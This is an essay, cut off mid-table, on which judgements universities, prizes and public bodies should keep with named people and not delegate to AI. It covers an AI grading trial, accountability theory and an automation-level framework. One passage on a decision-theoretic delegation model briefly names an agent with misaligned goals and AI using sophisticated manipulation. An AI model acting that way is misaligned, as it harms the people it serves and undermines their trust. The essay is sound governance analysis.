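# Which decisions an institution should not delegate to AI, and how to keep a named person accountable for them

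## What it means to delegate a judgement to AI

Universities, exam boards, journals, museums, research funders and public bodies issue judgements that other people rely on. A university certifies that a student earned a degree, and a museum attributes a painting to Rubens. Their staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the work. They mostly use large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions and can also read scanned pages. An institution delegates a judgement to AI when it lets the system's output settle a question without a person forming their own view. This can happen openly, when a rule gives the output immediate effect, or only in practice, when a person approves whatever the system produces.

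In April 2026 Rayed AlGhamdi, who teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, used Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, to grade sixty midterm papers with the students' consent. He describes the trial in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026). The answers were handwritten in a mixture of Arabic and English, and one question asked for drawings. The agent read his marking scheme, divided most of the papers among ten copies of the model and finished all sixty in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi had already marked 35 of the papers himself for comparison, but the other 25 had only the agent's marks. He read every grade report and spot-checked some papers before entering any marks in the university's system. Students then had at least five working days to look at their reports and could ask him to re-mark their papers by hand without giving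 a reason.

If Claude proposes 12 out of 20 for one of the 25, and the lecturer reads the report, sees nothing wrong with it and approves, who decided that the student got 12?

Formally, the lecturer made the judgement, since no mark counted until he approved it. But Claude produced the mark, and unless he went back to the script, he judged whether the report looked sound and hardly considered the student's answers. On twenty papers that he had marked himself, his marks and Claude's differed by half a mark or more on 116 of 440 separately marked items. He went back over these, overrode Claude on seven and raised eight of his own marks to match Claude's. He had already formed his own view of these answers, and when Claude's mark differed, he could give a reason for keeping or changing his own.

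### Core judgement, decision support, human in the loop

A core judgement, or load-bearing judgement, is one that the value of an institution's output depends on. For example, a degree has value because a competent person found that the student had met the standard. A misprinted certificate doesn't change that value, because the university can print another.

Decision support is AI output that a person may use while forming their own view. The software alone does not show whether a given use is support or delegation. A proposed mark of 12 is support if the lecturer has read the script and delegation if not. Mixed cases are common. According to The Star's *Lecturers at four Singapore universities use AI to grade students' work* (2026), lecturers at two Singapore universities use Gradescope, which scans handwritten answers and groups similar ones so that the examiner can give the whole group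 one grade. The examiner still judges the working but delegates the decision about whether the answers are alike, and a student whose unusual solution is put in the wrong group may get the wrong grade. Four of Singapore's public universities allow AI tools in grading that counts towards final scores.

The London School of Economics has tried to define the boundary in *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025). The guidance permits "AI-assisted" marking, in which staff use tools but oversee every stage and take the final decision. It bars "AI-generated" marking, in which a system produces marks with minimal or no human involvement, except for multiple-choice tests and similar formats that computers have long marked. In one example, which is plainly support, a lecturer notes how far each essay met the criteria and the model turns those notes into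 feedback. AlGhamdi's 25 papers don't fit neatly into either category, because the system produced the marks by itself but his involvement was more than minimal. A separate principle, that staff should normally do the primary reading themselves, would probably rule out marking them this way at LSE.

"Human in the loop" is a much weaker term than people who use it tend to assume, because it covers any arrangement in which a person acts between the AI's output and its effect, whether or not that person exercises judgement. Jisc, a British body that supports colleges and universities with technology, required human oversight throughout a year-long marking pilot. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) nonetheless describes the risk that a teacher will glance over the work and the AI's feedback and click "next". A teacher might do this partly out of laziness, but also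 because a thorough check uses up the time that teachers joined the pilot to save.

### Causing, answering for and being liable

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI easily shift between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. In practice, an institution usually needs to know who caused an outcome, who has to answer for it, and who is liable.

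Causing is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the model, the lecturer's approval and the marking scheme all caused the 12. A smudge on the scan would also count as a cause if it lowered the student's mark.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a university, the forum might be an exam board or an appeal panel. If the panel asks why the answer to question 5 earned half a mark, "the system proposed it and the report looked fine" explains why someone approved the mark, but not why the answer deserved it. A language model can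 supply reasons on request, often good ones, but it has no duty to give them and faces no consequences if the panel rejects them. An accountable person is therefore a named individual who must explain the decision, can change it and bears consequences if it was badly made.

Liability means exposure to legal sanction, either punishment or compensation. In the common-law tort of negligence, a claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty covers. Many wrong marks would not meet this test. A party that did nothing wrong can also be liable, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. A model could therefore cause a wrong mark that a lecturer has to explain and the university has to pay for.

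Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot have duties, be liable or be morally responsible. The legal claim is firm, since no legal system treats an AI as a person. The moral claim is more open to dispute, because it rests on their premise that an AI cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. An institution doesn't need to settle that dispute, because an appeal panel cannot impose consequences on a model in either case.

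The person nearest to a decision should not necessarily take all the blame for it. On the same account, blame requires that the person could have acted differently and could have foreseen the result. A lecturer who has one afternoon to approve 300 machine-made marks would be held accountable for errors he had no real chance of catching. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", and The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies the phrase to people who sign off AI output at work.

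### Why an institution is not a private user

Most discussion of delegating to AI concerns individuals. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, so that the system acts on the user's behalf. Someone who has an agent book a holiday sees the booking, decides whether it suits, and bears most of the loss if it doesn't. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work, and that much depends on how easily the delegator can verify and undo the result.

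When an institution delegates a judgement, the people who rely on the result are different from the people who delegated it. An employer who reads a transcript never sees the exam scripts, and a museum visitor cannot test whether a label is accurate. Both take the institution's word that somebody competent examined the work, and internal checks help them only if they have reason to believe the checks happened.

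Even official complaint bodies may have to take a person's word that they made a judgement themselves. The OIA, which adjudicates student complaints in England and Wales, can review facts, bias and the fairness of procedures, but not academic judgement. *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgement as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, which normally includes marks. In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that this protection depends on an expert having formed a view, and that who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. This is a commentator's reading, not a ruling, though it follows fairly directly from the definition. He also describes the case of an MBA student who complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The adjudicator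 gave more weight to the marker's own account than to a detection tool, which was reasonable but shows how little evidence an outsider has.

People affected by a decision also need someone to appeal to. Contestability is their ability to challenge the decision and have it reconsidered, and running the same model again is a poor substitute. When AlGhamdi had Claude re-mark fifteen papers a week later, no total changed by more than two marks out of 20. That consistency is useful in marking, but it means that if the model misreads a question, an appeal to the same model will probably repeat the mistake.

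### Fitts's list and the IBM line

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control, with nine co-authors, which compared the two. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which come to this:

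| Humans ahead in 1951 | Machines ahead in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising, using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
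| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues limited their list to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Critics have since objected that people and computers have no fixed strengths, and that automating one task changes the human tasks around it, often in ways no one planned. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main pattern in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better.

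If that is the whole rule, "exercising judgement" remains a human task only while humans are better at it. Anyone who wants people to keep making a judgement after that needs a reason that doesn't depend on who is better at it.

A widely shared page, said to come from a 1979 IBM training document, states that "A computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The evidence for its origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a tweet of February 2017. The page had turned up among the work papers of somebody's father, and its owner later reported that a flood had destroyed it in 2019. IBM's corporate archive searched several times without finding the document, but this proves little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website now prints the line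 above Bonderud's article *AI decision-making*, but credits only "IBM Training Manual, 1979", which adds no independent evidence. Another IBM slogan, "Machines should work. People should think", is better documented. Morris (2025), in *Motto Origin*, found it in the minutes of a February 1968 meeting and in an advertisement from about 1967. The 1979 page may well be genuine, but nothing shows that it was ever IBM policy.

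The argument has a gap in any case. Its conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and organisations routinely separate the two, as when ministers answer for decisions that officials took. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes the premise as well. He points out that people can monitor and correct computers far more thoroughly than they can employees, and that the only thing missing is social punishment, which is itself a means to better conduct. This is a strong point about reducing errors, but it is less help to a student who wants someone to explain a mark and, if the explanation fails, to change it.

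### What AI can do in late 2026

A general-purpose model can now read a handwritten script in two languages, apply a marking scheme, give a mark and write out its reasons. In AlGhamdi's comparison, the correlation between Claude's totals and his own was 0.97, and the average gap was 0.85 marks out of 20, with Claude marking slightly more generously. He calculated these figures after correcting errors on both sides, so they slightly overstate the agreement. Agreement was poor on two items about refresh rate and frame rate, where Claude tended to credit correct definitions that did not address the misleading advice in the question.

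Marking essays looks harder. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a test of two versions of ChatGPT on fifty undergraduate bioscience essays. The models' marks were fairly close to the human ones on average but matched them poorly on individual essays, and in one case the two marks differed by 40 points out of 100. The models gave weak essays higher marks than the human markers did, and strong essays lower ones. They returned a mark for every essay, and a reader who saw only the mark would seldom have had reason to doubt it.

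An institution can therefore nearly always get a plausible verdict from AI within minutes, with reasons attached. It still has to decide which judgements its people should make, including some that AI would get right. For each judgement it keeps, it also has to decide what a person must read, know and be free to change before the judgement is really theirs.

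## Reasons for keeping a judgement with people, and the case against

Institutions give five main reasons for keeping a judgement with their staff, and people often mix several together. "You can't let a machine decide someone's future" could mean that the machine will get it wrong, that nobody will answer for the result, or that the procedure insults the person concerned. Better AI would remove some of these reasons but not others, so it helps to separate them.

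| Reason | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whoever makes fewer mistakes should judge. AI makes more mistakes than qualified people. | People should judge. |
| Answerability | Somebody must be able to answer for a judgement that affects others. A machine cannot, and the people around it may lack the control or knowledge to answer fairly for what it does. | People should judge, so that somebody can answer. |
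| Respect | An institution owes serious consideration to anyone whose life it may change. Only a person can give that consideration. | A person should judge, even if AI would reach the same result. |
| Meaning | The institution's output is a qualified person's word that something meets a standard. A machine cannot give its word. | Without the person, the institution is issuing something else. |
| Capacity | An institution needs people who can judge well. People keep that ability only by using it. | People should go on judging. |

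### Accuracy

The claim that AI makes more mistakes than people is about particular systems at a particular time, and it can quickly become outdated. Forecasting shows this because events settle who was right. The platform Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points per question, a statistically significant gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer result is a statistical tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100 if the teams were equally good.

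Human professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The choice of AI also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. In a separate comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI has probably drawn level with people who have exceptional forecasting records, though the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. An organisation that barred AI forecasts in mid-2025 because professionals were clearly better would have had good evidence for doing so, but would have needed a different reason within a year.

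Most core judgements are never tested this way. No later event shows that an essay deserved 62 and not 68. A university can measure how often AI agrees with its examiners, but that doesn't show who was wrong when they disagree. Somebody has to go back to the script and argue it out, as AlGhamdi did with his disputed items. This makes it harder to show that AI marks essays worse than examiners do, or to notice when it no longer does.

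### Answerability

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do, so blaming its maker or operator seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) point out in *The Testimony Gap* that this can leave either nobody responsible or somebody unfairly blamed, as in the "moral crumple zone".

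A gap in responsibility can arise even among people who mean well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate what the weapon can do. As a result, no one both understands its limits and expects to answer for what it does. The same could easily happen with marking software if its developers knew that it misread unusual answers but the examiners who signed the marks did not.

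A more accurate system would give fewer wrong marks, but a student who got one would still need somebody to explain it. An institution can meet that need by appointing an accountable person who also knows the system's limits. Answerability is therefore mainly a reason to have such a person, and only indirectly a reason to have them make every judgement. They must still make some judgements, because nobody can explain a mark without forming a view of the student's answer.

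### The Non-Delegable Core

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that a person must be directly involved in making some government decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough. These decisions, which they call the "Non-Delegable Core", involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues instead base their argument on a machine's inability to bear responsibility, and leave open how good its decisions might be.

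They argue that the problem gets worse as AI improves, because people become less able to second-guess the system usefully and face more pressure to defer to it. They call this the accountability-capability paradox. They also cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

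One objection is that people wrote the rules the system applies, so people have already decided. Engin and colleagues reply that the Core covers the cases that rules cannot foresee. They also would not accept a second AI as a check on the first, because that lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. They take more seriously the objection that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They agree, but reply that this improves the decisions without making anyone accountable for them.

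The weak step in the argument is from "a person must answer for the decision" to "a person must be present when it is made". In their own description of traditional government, a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under their authority, but no minister can have been present for more than a few. They could fairly reply that a civil servant was present, and that every link in the chain was a person who could be asked for reasons. But that reply suggests that accountability is not the only reason to want a human decision in, say, a child protection case, and part of the appeal is surely that the family deserves one.

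The Core also covers less than its name suggests. Engin and colleagues say it does not apply where no fundamental right, coercive power or irreversible consequence is at stake, which excludes museum labels and most marking. They add a second level for harm that shows up only across many decisions, as when a platform's moderation gradually narrows public debate. At this level they ask for continuous monitoring, with power to correct the pattern, but do not require a person in each decision. A research funder might need the same monitoring if its screening software slightly disfavoured one kind of applicant, since no single rejection would reveal the bias.

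### Respect

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that it can be wrong to leave a decision to AI even if the AI decides correctly. Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. She argues that the person affected deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Without it, the person doesn't get what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect", which roughly means being treated as a person who counts, whatever their merits. Susienka thinks the judge or doctor loses something too, because taking responsibility for others is part of their own dignity. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones.

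This argument does not depend on accuracy, so more accurate AI would not weaken it. One objection is that a person may decide a case without considering it at all. An official who clears a benefit claim every two minutes bears very little moral weight. Another objection is that the people concerned may want something different. A defendant might well prefer a procedure that was less likely to jail her wrongly to a judge who would look her in the eye, and it is hard to see how respect for her could require a court to overrule that choice. A waivable right to a human judge would meet this second objection, and Susienka's conclusion seems to leave room for one.

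Susienka limits the dignity argument to high-stakes decisions where the decider has duties towards the person concerned. That could include dismissing a medical student in her final year, but hardly grading a midterm paper worth 20 marks. A painting has no dignity, so an institution would need another reason to leave its attribution to a scholar.

### Meaning

If no examiner looked at a student's work, the degree certificate is misleading, even if an examiner would have given the same marks.

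Sparrow and Flenady support this idea with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, without knowing that this is a reason to get out. The child has said the words but can't really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine cannot assert anything either, because nobody can hold it responsible for its output. In their view, that output gives no reason for belief unless one or more people accept responsibility for it.

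This seems too strong. Most people believe a thermometer because thermometers are usually right, without thinking about who vouches for it. A well-tested marking system would give an employer evidence about a student in much the same way. But a certificate is also the university's word that people with the right expertise reached a conclusion.

A person can also vouch for a judgement without making it. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, a dean could apparently turn 300 machine-made marks into testimony by accepting responsibility for them, without reading a script. Whether somebody has to read the scripts depends on what the university tells people. It could announce that a tested system had marked the exams and that the university guaranteed the system's error rate. That qualification might be perfectly good, and some employers might prefer it, but it would be different from the old one,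 and the university would be misleading employers if it let them confuse the two. The meaning reason therefore still holds however accurate the machine becomes, but only for as long as people want an expert's word.

### Robbins on evaluation

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020) that machines should output only descriptions and leave evaluations to people. In his example, software that labels a photograph may use "man", "black bag" and "inside", but not "suspicious" or "bad". Philosophers call "suspicious" a thick evaluative term because it both describes and condemns, and "bad" a thin one because it only condemns. The software may report that a man is alone and loitering, but a person must decide whether that makes him suspicious. Otherwise the machine controls what counts as suspicious, which might be nothing more than being black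 in a white neighbourhood.

*What machines shouldn't do* (Robbins, 2025) gives four reasons for the rule. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, and machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. They also should not be in a position to change people's values. Finally, current AI cannot supply the considerations that would justify its verdicts.

The last of these is less convincing now, since models like the one AlGhamdi tested give reasons that a marker can compare with the script. The stated reasons may not have produced the mark, but the same is true of human markers. The point about measurement also applies to human examiners, because nobody can measure how well they evaluate.

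The worry about values is stronger, and accuracy would not remove it. If one model marked most of the essays in a subject, students would learn to write what it marked highly, and the standard for a good essay would change without anyone deciding to change it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this risk for whole populations, where a few developers could shift what very many people prefer because models inherit values from their training and from corporate design decisions.

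Under this rule, a machine may not mark a thesis or choose a grant, because "original" and "excellent" are evaluations. It may attribute a painting to Rubens, because "by Rubens" is a description, and he either painted the picture or didn't. In the abstract for a 2022 talk, *What Machine’s Shouldn’t Do*, Robbins proposed a different test, that machines should make only decisions that need no justifying explanation and whose success someone could in principle prove. He thinks this leads to the same restriction, but the second test would bar a machine from attributing the painting, because other scholars expect an argument for an attribution.

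### Capacity

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By institutions they mean the shared norms of a field such as law or higher education, which particular courts and universities put into practice. They describe three kinds of damage. Staff lose skills when they hand over the tasks that use them. Automating choices removes the moments when people would have stopped, reflected or disagreed. And people who work through machines deal with one another less, so they lose the shared purpose that lets an institution change course.

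Some of these reasons depend on AI being unreliable. Hartzog and Silbey complain that staff have to repair its mistakes, but this should happen less as systems improve. Institutions would also have less need for experts who can catch errors, although people who were out of practice would find the remaining errors harder to spot.

Better AI would not reduce the need to revise standards. Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, which turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the vaccine succeeded. Perfect selection of polio projects would not have settled what the charity should do next. It needed people who understood the work well enough to see that its purpose had changed. Better AI therefore makes human capacity less valuable as a safeguard against error, but institutions still need it to set standards.

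"Death sentence" is too strong as a general verdict on AI. AlGhamdi still exercised his judgement when he marked papers first and then compared his marks with Claude's, although Hartzog and Silbey hold that AI wears institutions down whenever people use it as designed. The capacity reason supports having people do enough of the judging to maintain the skill. That may be a fraction of the cases, and the reason doesn't entitle any individual student to have a person judge their work.

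### What reserving a decision can cost

Keeping a judgement with people can harm those it affects. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical methods, on matters such as success in training and reoffending. The statistical methods usually did as well or better. William Grove and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in a meta-analysis in 2000. Formulas also have the important advantage of treating identical cases identically. Two examiners may mark the same script differently, and one examiner may mark it differently on different days.

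A judge who sets bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions and found that better predictions could have reduced crime without jailing more people. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) also accepts that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges, and adds that AI systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors.

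If a formula would wrongly detain fewer people than a judge, a court that insists on a judge will detain some people who could have gone home, for the sake of a principle they may not share. This harm is easy to overlook because institutions seldom look for human error. AlGhamdi noticed that he had set some marks too low only because he could compare them with Claude's. Also, for many people the alternative to AI is no expert at all. *The social consequences of AI delegation* lists help where professionals are unavailable or unaffordable among the benefits, and a small museum without a specialist is in that position. Even Engin and colleagues say that a state fails the public if it declines a capable system that would materially improve people's lives.

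Where this evidence applies, accuracy becomes a reason to delegate. Anyone who still defends a human hearing on grounds of respect has to say how many additional wrong decisions they would accept to keep it, because it is implausible that a hearing is worth any number of them.

The evidence applies best to predictions that somebody can later check, such as whether an applicant will finish the course, rather than to judgements such as whether a thesis is original. Even with predictions, someone has to choose what to predict and decide which errors to tolerate. Susienka gives the example of a bank that sets its system to avoid risky borrowers even though this means rejecting some safe ones, and making the system more accurate cannot settle whether that is fair.

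She also discusses COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending in the United States. It was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and whether it is fair depends largely on the definition of fairness used. But the case shows that replacing a biased judge with a program can move the bias somewhere less visible.

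### A model of when delegation pays

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty. A principal, here the institution, must decide whether to let an agent, here the AI, choose on its behalf, without knowing exactly what the agent believes or wants. The model's three variables are accuracy (how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth), alignment (how closely its goals match the principal's) and reach (the range of actions and problems open to it).

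Suppose first that the principal and the agent differ only in their beliefs. The principal thinks the world is equally likely to be in state *a* or state *b*. She can bet on either state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so each bet is worth 0 to her on average. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to *a* when *a* is true, and 0.9 to *b* when *b* is true. It will always pick the winning bet, so delegating is worth 1 to her.

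In the model's technical sense, the principal "values" the agent if she expects delegation to do at least as well as her own choice in every possible decision problem. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that this holds exactly when she totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any number t, if she learned that the agent expected X to be at least t, she would expect so too:

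E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's goals can also differ from the principal's, universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. For every pair of actions, if the principal would prefer one after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals and that the set of possible actions is rich enough. Intuitively, if they disagree about even one pair, the principal may face a choice between those two actions, and she would then do better to choose for herself.

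Institutions seldom need to delegate everything, and the requirement is weaker within a limited domain. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet that pays 1 − *x* dollars if it rains and loses *x* dollars if it doesn't. The principal does not know *x* in advance and gives rain a probability of 0.5. The agent's probability will be either 0.6 or 0.4, but the principal believes the agent is far too cautious. She thinks rain is certain if the agent's probability is 0.6 and impossible if it is 0.4. If *x* is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the agent makes the same choice she would have made alone. If *x* is between those values, the agent takes the bet only when rain is coming, which is better than she could do. She therefore never does worse by delegating bets of this kind. The two can still disagree about a particular bet. At *x* = 0.9, she would take the bet if she knew that the agent's probability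 was 0.6, but the agent would refuse it.

The agent in this example shares her goals and differs only in its beliefs, but different goals can be just as harmless in a narrow domain. A journal could use a model biased towards fashionable topics to check whether a manuscript's references exist, because the bias would not affect that check. The bias would matter a great deal in choosing what to publish. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject AI for a well-defined task, but it is a reason against handing over a whole admissions or editorial process, in which problems will arise that nobody listed beforehand.

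Reach complicates the comparison, because a more capable agent faces different problems. The principal has to compare her results on the problems she would face with the agent's results on the problems it would face. For example, an AI could comment on every draft of every essay, which no lecturer has time to do, and this could be worth having even if its idea of a good essay were slightly wrong. But reach can also do harm, and Herrmann and colleagues list sophisticated manipulation among the options that an AI might have and people lack.

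The paper's model assumes that both sides are ideal reasoners who maximise expected utility, which the paper acknowledges is rarely true in practice. For institutions, it matters more that the model gives an action the same payoff whoever chooses it. This is reasonable for a bet on rain, but it leaves out considerations of respect and meaning, which both imply that a correct verdict can lose some of its value if no person reached it. An institution could include that loss in its calculation, but it would have to decide for itself how large the loss was.

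### When "never" is the right word

A rule that AI must never make a certain judgement covers future systems as well as present ones. Concerns about accuracy can't justify such a rule, because future systems may be more accurate, so a ban based on accuracy should include a date for retesting. The need for someone to answer for the results justifies waiting until someone properly can, which could take a month or prove impossible. The need to preserve people's ability to make a kind of judgement justifies keeping some of those judgements with people, but not any particular one.

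The argument from respect makes it defensible never to delegate the gravest decisions about a person to AI, except perhaps where that person would prefer it. The argument from meaning rules out delegation only while the institution tells people that a qualified person made the judgement, and the institution can change what it tells them. One university could keep all its marking with examiners while another delegated much of it, and both could be right, provided that employers knew how each degree was marked.

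## How to sort an institution's tasks step by step

An institution that wants people to keep making its core judgements must first identify those judgements, and a list of its software won't show where they are. "We use AI in admissions" could mean that a program reads postcodes or that it rejects applicants. *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, which looks at how US agencies decide benefit claims, describes the same problem in government. A federal memo required impact assessments, public consultation and fallback systems for AI in government services. Those safeguards may suit a program that acts alone, such as Michigan's fraud detection algorithm. But few people would want a public consultation about machines that read text, which the US Postal Service has used since 1965.

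It makes more sense to sort the steps within a process than to label the whole process. The institution should begin by listing the outputs that outsiders rely on, such as certificates, labels, grants and rulings. Beside each one, it should write what it claims by issuing that output, in one sentence an outsider would recognise.

Suppose a short-story prize receives 1,000 entries and announces ten winners. Its claim might be "a jury of writers chose the ten best stories entered". Writing this down may start an argument among the organisers about whether it means that a juror read every story. They should settle this before an entrant asks.

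The institution then splits the work behind each output into seven steps: gathering material, checking its form, screening, assessing, deciding, giving reasons and hearing appeals. Some outputs need fewer steps (an exam usually has no screening), and one step can include part of another. If AI summarises the stories while gathering them, and the jurors read only the summaries, AI has already done part of the assessing.

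### Types and levels of automation

This way of dividing work comes from engineering. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for people who controlled undersea vehicles from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a version that runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
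|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
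| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

A single level of automation can't describe a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave each of four types of function its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, an air traffic system might collect radar data almost entirely by itself while a controller still chooses how to keep two aircraft apart.

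To choose a level of automation, a designer first considers how it would affect the person. It might reduce their workload, but it might also make them lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much or get out of practice. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

The seven steps adapt this model to institutions. The model comes from cockpits and control rooms, which have no applicants, so it does not cover giving reasons or hearing appeals.

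The model is more useful for dividing up work than for predicting how people will behave. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with their colleague David Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. At level 5, for example, an examiner must approve each mark but could do so without reading the script.

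### Four questions for each step

Once the steps are on paper, put the same questions to each of them:

1. Would the output still be what it claims to be if no qualified person had done this?
2. Is there an agreed standard against which to count errors?
3. Can somebody notice an error and reverse it?
4. Could somebody explain the result to the person affected?

An institution can use the question about the claim to identify core judgements. In a story competition, the winners are still the jury's choice if no qualified person checks the length of the stories, but not if no juror assesses them. As with degrees, the institution can change the answer by openly changing the claim.

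Many tasks mix work that has an agreed standard, such as keeping to a word limit, with work that doesn't, such as deciding which option is "best". *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) separates the two in reviews of scientific papers. A reviewer who writes that somebody else proposed the method earlier is checking a fact, while one who writes that the paper is not novel enough for the conference is judging its value. Both comments are about novelty, but only the first can be wrong in a way that everyone would accept.

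Na and Kim had language models sort 17,654 comments on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The models classed about 80% of the comments as checks of a paper against its own claims or the field's standards, and 17% as judgements of its value or its fit with the conference. This suggests that a lot of reviewing is checking, and a journal could at least try to count the errors AI makes in that work. But checking also takes interpretation, and one sentence about a paper's importance may decide whether it is accepted, even after twenty about its methods. Checks and value judgements are also hard to tell apart. In a smaller set of 470 comments, the models found 75 value judgements, while five human readers, taken together, found 51. People, rather than AI, should therefore decide which tasks are checks and which are value judgements.

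Where a standard exists, the institution should measure errors before it delegates. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) requires staff to assess accuracy and reliability before automating a decision, so that clients do not lose benefits they are entitled to. MSD can check decisions against the rules that define entitlement, but there is no such standard for choosing the best story.

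Whether anyone would notice an error often depends on its direction. A juror reads a story that AI wrongly advances and puts it aside, but no juror sees one that AI wrongly rejects, and the author's rejection letter gives no sign of a mistake. Some errors are easier to catch. For example, an author wrongly disqualified for exceeding 5,000 words can count the words and complain, though the complaint has to arrive before the organisers announce the winners.

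The best way to find out whether the person responsible could explain a result is to have them explain a recent case as if to the applicant, then answer a follow-up question. If they can only read out the AI's reasons, somebody needs to do more of the step themselves.

People should keep the core judgements, though AI can still offer decision support. If the claim would survive without a qualified person, the institution can delegate the step where it can count errors and reverse them. If it can count them but not reverse them, it should test the system first and have a person confirm the results that would do most harm. Without an agreed standard, it would be risky to delegate even a step outside the claim, because nobody could tell whether the AI was doing it badly. For the story prize, the answers come out roughly like this:

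| Step | Work | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collect the stories and remove authors' names | AI |
| Check form | Apply the word limit and deadline | AI, with a person confirming each disqualification |
| Screen | Reduce 1,000 stories to 100 | People, unless the prize changes its claim |
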